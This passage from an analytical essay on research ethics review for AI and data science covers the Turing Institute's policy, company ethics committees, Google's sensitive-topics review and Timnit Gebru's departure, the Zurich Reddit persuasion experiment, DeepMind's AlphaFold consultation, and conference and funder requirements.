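The Alan Turing Institute planned to go further than Stanford. Kirstie Whitaker, one of Petermann's co-authors and then chair of the institute's ethics advisory group, set out the idea in a talk at Exeter, *Continuous Integration for Ethical, Collaborative Data Science* (Whitaker, 2021). The idea came from continuous integration, a software development practice in which programmers combine and test small changes throughout a project. Researchers and ethics reviewers would likewise stay in contact from the first plans to publication and beyond. They would keep the project's documents up to date and hold reviews at points such as gaining access to open data, analysing it and publishing the results.

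Petermann and co-authors say this would require permanent specialist staff, a pool of practising researchers as reviewers, and someone with the authority to refuse a project that already had funding.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy* (2025), last reviewed in December 2024, describes a more conventional process. Researchers complete a self-assessment and then a fuller form, which staff sort by level of concern. At least one reviewer and a panel then consider the form, and the most serious cases go to the chief executive, who can withhold approval. The policy improves on the usual remit by covering most research that the institute carries out or supports with staff or equipment, whether or not it involves human subjects.

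The timing of review has changed less. The policy states only a preference for review before the research starts. Staff may later check whether the researchers have met any binding conditions, and the panel can then change its opinion, but the policy requires no further rounds during analysis or before publication. It also doesn't mention the plan for continuous review, the most ambitious example in *Looking before we leap*. The institute, which proposed the plan, may have abandoned it or may practise parts of it informally.

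### Cost and delay

The time required may be one reason. Petermann and co-authors accept that their procedure could take several times as many hours as committee members and staff now give, and say it is an option only for institutions ready to invest in it. They also cite Ferretti and colleagues, who study ethics committees and warn that overlapping reviews could become inefficient and confusing. These objections are serious for committees that already have heavy workloads.

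Stanford's experience suggests that the first stage is manageable. Researchers did not mind writing about a page, although nearly all interviewees said they would not have time for a much more burdensome process. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that an initial sorting by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that senior academics have to read. The institute did have to allow extra time in its grant round.

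The burden of the later stages is harder to estimate because people have so little experience with them. A review before publication could delay a paper while a competitor publishes first, and a check after three years would require people to trace what had become of the work. Petermann and co-authors sensibly reserve the extra reviews for high-risk projects, but that makes the initial sorting even more important.

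### Whether a committee may refuse a project for its effects on society

Workshop participants disagreed sharply about what a committee should do with a worrying impact statement, and Petermann and co-authors leave the question open. Some participants thought research institutions should not judge whether research is appropriate by its possible effects on society. They feared that researchers would come to see committees as policing things that had not happened. They preferred to require the statement without requiring the committee to evaluate its substance. Others replied that the statements would reveal some cases in which the risk to society was clearly too great, and that committees should take this into account in their decisions.

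None of the Stanford researchers surveyed disagreed more than mildly with giving the panel power to reject especially problematic proposals. Eleven of the 16 interviewees supported it to some degree, though five of them stressed that researchers should first have a chance to revise their plans. The doubters were mostly engineers. One argued that ethical concerns about the outcome of research can make the work more important to do. A medical researcher pointed out that an ordinary ethics committee would face serious consequences if it approved many harmful experiments, whereas the Stanford panel would not.

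The argument about academic freedom has some force, since predictions about society are much less certain than predictions about a drug's side effects, and a cautious committee could block valuable work. But a statement that nobody evaluates seems unlikely to achieve much. Stanford's early applicants played down their projects' risks even though they knew a panel would read their statements. Stanford's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, because the panel can delay a grant and recommend against it, but researchers can still seek money elsewhere. A university committee that could forbid the work would need a higher threshold and published criteria.

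### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich raised questions about both when ethics review should happen and how much power it should have. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They did not tell users about the experiment, and in some comments the AI claimed to be, for example, a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor.

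After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university said that a faculty ethics committee had considered the study exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers did not follow the last recommendation.

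The researchers also changed the design after the review. According to the moderators, the original plan was to use arguments based on general values. The researchers later tailored replies to each user's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, which a second model inferred from the user's earlier posts. The moderators complained that the researchers had not consulted the committee about this change.

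The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but the researchers later decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before the studies began.

Under the procedure Petermann and co-authors propose, the switch to personal profiling should have triggered a new review, provided that the researchers reported it. That review might still have achieved little, since the committee had seen serious problems the first time but its advice was not binding.

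## Review in company laboratories, at AI conferences and by funders

Companies carry out a large share of AI research, and the American Common Rule does not require ethics review of research they fund themselves. Microsoft, Meta and Google have nevertheless set up review committees. Because no law requires these committees, each company decides what its committee examines, who sits on it and whether to disclose its decisions. Petermann and co-authors list the lack of transparency in company reviews as the last of their six challenges.

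### What company committees do

Committee members from several companies described a broader review than most universities conduct. One company had a committee for research on human subjects and a separate process for everything else, because much of its work used environmental or other non-personal data. There, reviewers considered a project's possible effects on society and whether it fitted the company's public commitments. Companies can also afford full-time staff to train researchers and study the likely effects of their work, while most university committees depend on volunteers.

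One company committee met project teams while they were collecting data and again before they published, and later checked whether the effects it had feared had occurred. This is close to the multi-stage review that the authors recommend, but they could not tell whether other companies did the same. Some committees could only give advice, while others could halt a project or send it back to an earlier stage.

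Many companies publish ethical principles and "red lines", meaning research they refuse to do. After employees protested against a contract with the US Department of Defense, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Many academic participants said their institutions avoid red lines because banning certain topics could conflict with academic openness. Red lines at least make clear to researchers which work is not allowed, though some participants complained that nobody could see how companies applied their principles.

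The company committees included engineers, researchers, lawyers and operations staff. None of the committees interviewed had a lay member or an outside expert, so employees alone decided which risks mattered. Some did consult outsiders on particular projects, and one said it had spoken to more than 25 experts about a piece of biomedical research. But companies often ask such advisers to sign non-disclosure agreements, which can last for ever and carry severe financial penalties. A small charity or a member of a marginalised group might sensibly refuse to sign, and the company would then miss the views its own staff are least likely to hold.

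These accounts could not be compared with the committees' decisions, because many companies keep those private. A committee that had never refused a project could have described itself in much the same way.

Petermann and co-authors also cite *Ethics Owners* (2020), in which Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf found that ethics work in Silicon Valley often concentrates on corporate values and legal risk. Other research suggests that university committees have a similar weakness and sometimes act to spare their institution embarrassment. The conflict of interest is greater, however, when a company reviews research on a product it sells.

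### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google is the main example given of this conflict. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal in 2020, describes how Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects, such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The policy, which Reuters' sources said began in June 2020, covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services.

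Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to show its technology in a negative light. One was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide the real challenges. The draft warned that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the authors removed all references to Google products.

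Another of the three papers showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said that its lawyers had corrected legal terms. Lawyers have good reason to check a statement that a system infringes copyright, but changing "dangers" to "risks" does not seem to correct a legal term.

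All this was closer to publication control than to ethics review. An ethics committee should protect people from harmful research, whereas Google's reviewers seem to have been protecting the company from its own researchers' findings. Petermann and co-authors present the case as a problem of transparency in ethics review, but it may be a better argument for separating the two kinds of review. It also counts against their suggestion that ethics committees recruit legal, communications or marketing staff.

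### The departure of Timnit Gebru

The best-known dispute over a Google paper led to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who ran the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and several colleagues had submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental impact. Fortune (2020) reports that both sides agree she left after Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru announced on Twitter on 2 December 2020 that Google had fired her. Google said that she had resigned.

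The case became public in December 2020, not in 2021 as Petermann and co-authors write. They also write that Google fired the researcher after blocking the paper under the sensitive topics policy, but Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through that review.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails from both sides. In hers, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then a senior manager ordered her to retract it by 27 November, at a meeting called a few hours in advance. She later learned that her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not know who had written them. She replied in detail, and the only response was a repeat of the order.

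Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. They had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers concluded that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. By Dean's account, Gebru set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone consulted and their exact comments, and said that she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation.

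Gebru denied resigning. In a post quoted by Information Age, she said she had asked for "simple conditions" and had promised to respond after her holiday. Google had also objected to her email to an internal list for women and their allies, saying it was inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager.

The emails don't establish whether Gebru resigned, but they show how little the process protected the authors. Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the paper for submission before the reviewers responded. Managers then ordered the authors to withdraw it, and Google did not tell Gebru who had advised them. Even if Dean was right about the missing research, the authors could have added it. The paper appeared in the conference's proceedings in 2021.

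In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell as well, for moving electronic files outside the company. BusinessLIVE reports that at a staff meeting that month, Dean admitted the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said a senior research director would clarify the rules. Google also promised a questionnaire by the end of June to assess a project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. These changes could help Google's researchers know what to expect, but they would not let anyone outside the company judge whether the reviews were fair.

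### Published criteria and outside members

Petermann and co-authors want company laboratories to publish their review criteria and explain how they reach decisions. Companies should also report how many studies they approved, amended and rejected, and why, with some example cases, real or hypothetical. They should consult outside experts more often, and preferably give committee seats to these experts and to people with experiential expertise. Petermann and co-authors found no company laboratory that had published its criteria or had outside members on its committee.

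Openness would also benefit a company's university partners, since the company might otherwise censor their joint findings to protect its reputation. But a count of decisions could be hard to interpret. A committee that rejects nothing may be lax or may have persuaded researchers to improve their projects, as Stanford's panel did with some of the 41 it supported. Outsiders would therefore learn more from the reasons for each decision and the changes requested than from the totals.

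Companies object that rivals could learn their research plans. Workshop participants suggested discussing ethical problems in general terms, or in semi-private forums such as the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other groups together. The authors add that companies should then report what they did in response. The objection has some force against publishing details of unfinished projects, but much less against publishing criteria, since a competitor would learn little from knowing that a committee asks about surveillance.

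The authors give DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a favourable example. It consulted more than 30 outside experts about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) explain in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* that the company needed advice in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. The experts concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and many argued for free access.

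DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence, but the experts it consulted persuaded it to include them with clear labels. They also encouraged DeepMind to support work on neglected tropical diseases. DeepMind's internal review committee, which meets every two weeks and includes ethicists, engineers and policy staff, then endorsed the release. The public database has since grown to more than 200 million predicted structures.

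This is a good model for seeking advice, but the case was a fairly easy test because many of the experts favoured a release that would also bring the company prestige. It does not show what DeepMind would have done if the experts had opposed the release. They advised the committee but had no seats on it. The account is also DeepMind's own, and Dawn Bloxwich, who co-wrote it, took part in the research for *Looking before we leap* and spoke at its launch.

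DeepMind said it had consulted 50 experts on AlphaFold 3, a later version, but academics criticised it for first publishing the work without open code. According to ASBMB Today, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, which published the work, appeared to suggest that the reasons included biosecurity, but DeepMind never explicitly said so. Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the company had withheld the code on the experts' advice or for commercial reasons.

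### Tighter control over publication

Reports from 2025 suggest that some companies have become more secretive. In April the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

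The main reason seems to have been competition. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, the company held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company may reasonably keep a new technique to itself for six months, but if it also withholds unfavourable comparisons, the published research will give a misleading picture of its products.

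OpenAI faced a similar accusation in December 2025, this time about its economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a *WIRED* report in which four anonymous sources said that the company had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's possible economic harms, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two employees. Gizmodo reports that one of those employees, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues that the economic research team was in effect becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope.

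These reports rely largely on unnamed or former employees, and the companies' critics cannot examine papers that were never published. This is a reason to want the figures that Petermann and co-authors request, and to have them cover publication decisions too. An ethics committee's approval rate would count a study as approved even if the communications department later stopped it.

Safety tests by outside organisations would not fill the gap. METR, the non-profit that Cunningham joined, develops tests of whether AI models threaten public safety, according to Gizmodo. Such tests examine a model, whereas an ethics committee member reviews a proposed study, including how it will treat participants and data subjects, and may help to stop it. Access to a model does not give testers a vote on whether the company should scrape a new dataset or run an experiment on its users.

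### What conferences can require

AI conferences have some influence over both university and company researchers, who want their papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader societal impact, covering its benefits, limitations and risks. The organisers provided guidance, and a group of reviewers specifically assessed the statements.

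Some researchers objected that the statements were a burden and would become a box-ticking exercise. Others feared that the statements would discourage certain kinds of research, or said that theoretical work was too far from any application for anyone to predict its effects. A participant in the workshops held by Petermann and co-authors raised the same problem about small technical advances, such as a cheaper way to train an image detector. The problem is real, because such a method could serve a hospital or a surveillance agency equally well, and a paper that mentioned both uses would tell readers little they could not guess.

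In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with ethics questions in a checklist for submitted papers, which it still used in 2022. This reduced the burden, particularly for theorists. It did less to address the complaint about box-ticking, because a checklist is easier to complete without thinking than a statement. But a short question that every author must answer may catch an obvious omission, such as a missing ethics approval, more reliably than a statement would.

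The Partnership on AI goes further, recommending that conferences and journals ask for impact statements, make a paper's possible consequences a criterion for peer review, and send risky papers to a separate multidisciplinary panel. *A culture of ethical AI* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Partnership on AI and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, identifies ways conference organisers could encourage ethical reflection.

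Conference rules can probably change what researchers report. The much higher rate of reported ethics reviews at NeurIPS than at AAAI is consistent with this, though the two conferences may also attract different work. It is much less certain that the rules change the research itself. Authors submit a paper when the work is largely finished, so a conference can refuse to publish it but cannot undo the data collection. Conferences also have no influence over work that a company decides not to submit, so the tighter controls of 2025 are a problem for this approach.

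Conferences face the same shortage of labour as ethics committees. Petermann and co-authors acknowledge that peer reviewers are unpaid, already have a hard task and often lack clear standards to apply.

### What funders can require

Funders can act before researchers have collected any data. Petermann and co-authors recommend that funders require an impact statement with each grant application, much as Stanford does for its own AI grants. They also mention a proposal by Allison Gardner and colleagues for a "Trustworthy AI Statement", in which applicants for grants or public contracts would explain how their work will meet European standards for trustworthy AI.

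Some workshop participants wanted funders to reward research that benefits society, as well as asking applicants to reduce risks. The paper points out that people disagree about what counts as a public benefit, and that a benefit to the powerful may harm others. It suggests that any definition would need at least public consultation. Requiring applicants to describe risks seems easier to introduce, because a funder can do so without first deciding what a good society looks like.

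A funder's main advantage is that it can withhold money until the applicant gives a satisfactory answer, but this doesn't work on a company that pays for its own research. Funders could impose conditions on public money for joint projects with companies, which would cover at least some of the work that company committees review in private.

### How people received the report

The Arts and Humanities Research Council, which paid for the project, endorsed it most strongly. Its parent body, UKRI, said in 2022 that the council had incorporated the recommendations into its new Responsible AI Programme, but did not specify which ones or whether applicants would have to write impact statements. UKRI said this before the report came out, and the council had chosen the Ada Lovelace Institute as a partner in the programme. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the council changed how it awards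 grants.

UKRI also listed DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Facebook Research and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as having expressed interest, which does not commit them to adopting any recommendation. It said two British bodies, the UK Research Integrity Office and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, were exploring how funders and policymakers could encourage researchers to consider effects on society.

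Research Professional News' *Traditional review mechanisms not addressing challenges of growing data science field* covered the report's main warning, that review processes were failing to deal with AI and data science. Times Higher Education highlighted the unfamiliar relationship between researchers and data subjects. Whittaker's *AI Ethics*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, recounts that at the report's launch in January 2023, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who chaired the panel, asked whether anyone could have foreseen the ethical effects of the World Wide Web when its inventor proposed it. Her question is a fair challenge to impact statements, but less so to the later reviews that the report recommends.

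The speakers included Bloxwich from DeepMind, Quinn Waeiss from Stanford and three of the report's authors. Tempini presented the work again at a seminar in April 2023, announced by Digit (2023), and Kherroubi Garcia wrote the summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, so neither the seminar nor the summary is an independent assessment. Press coverage and invitations to speak show that the report reached people concerned with research ethics. It would be evidence of influence if a committee changed its procedure and cited the report as a reason, or if a company published its criteria in response.
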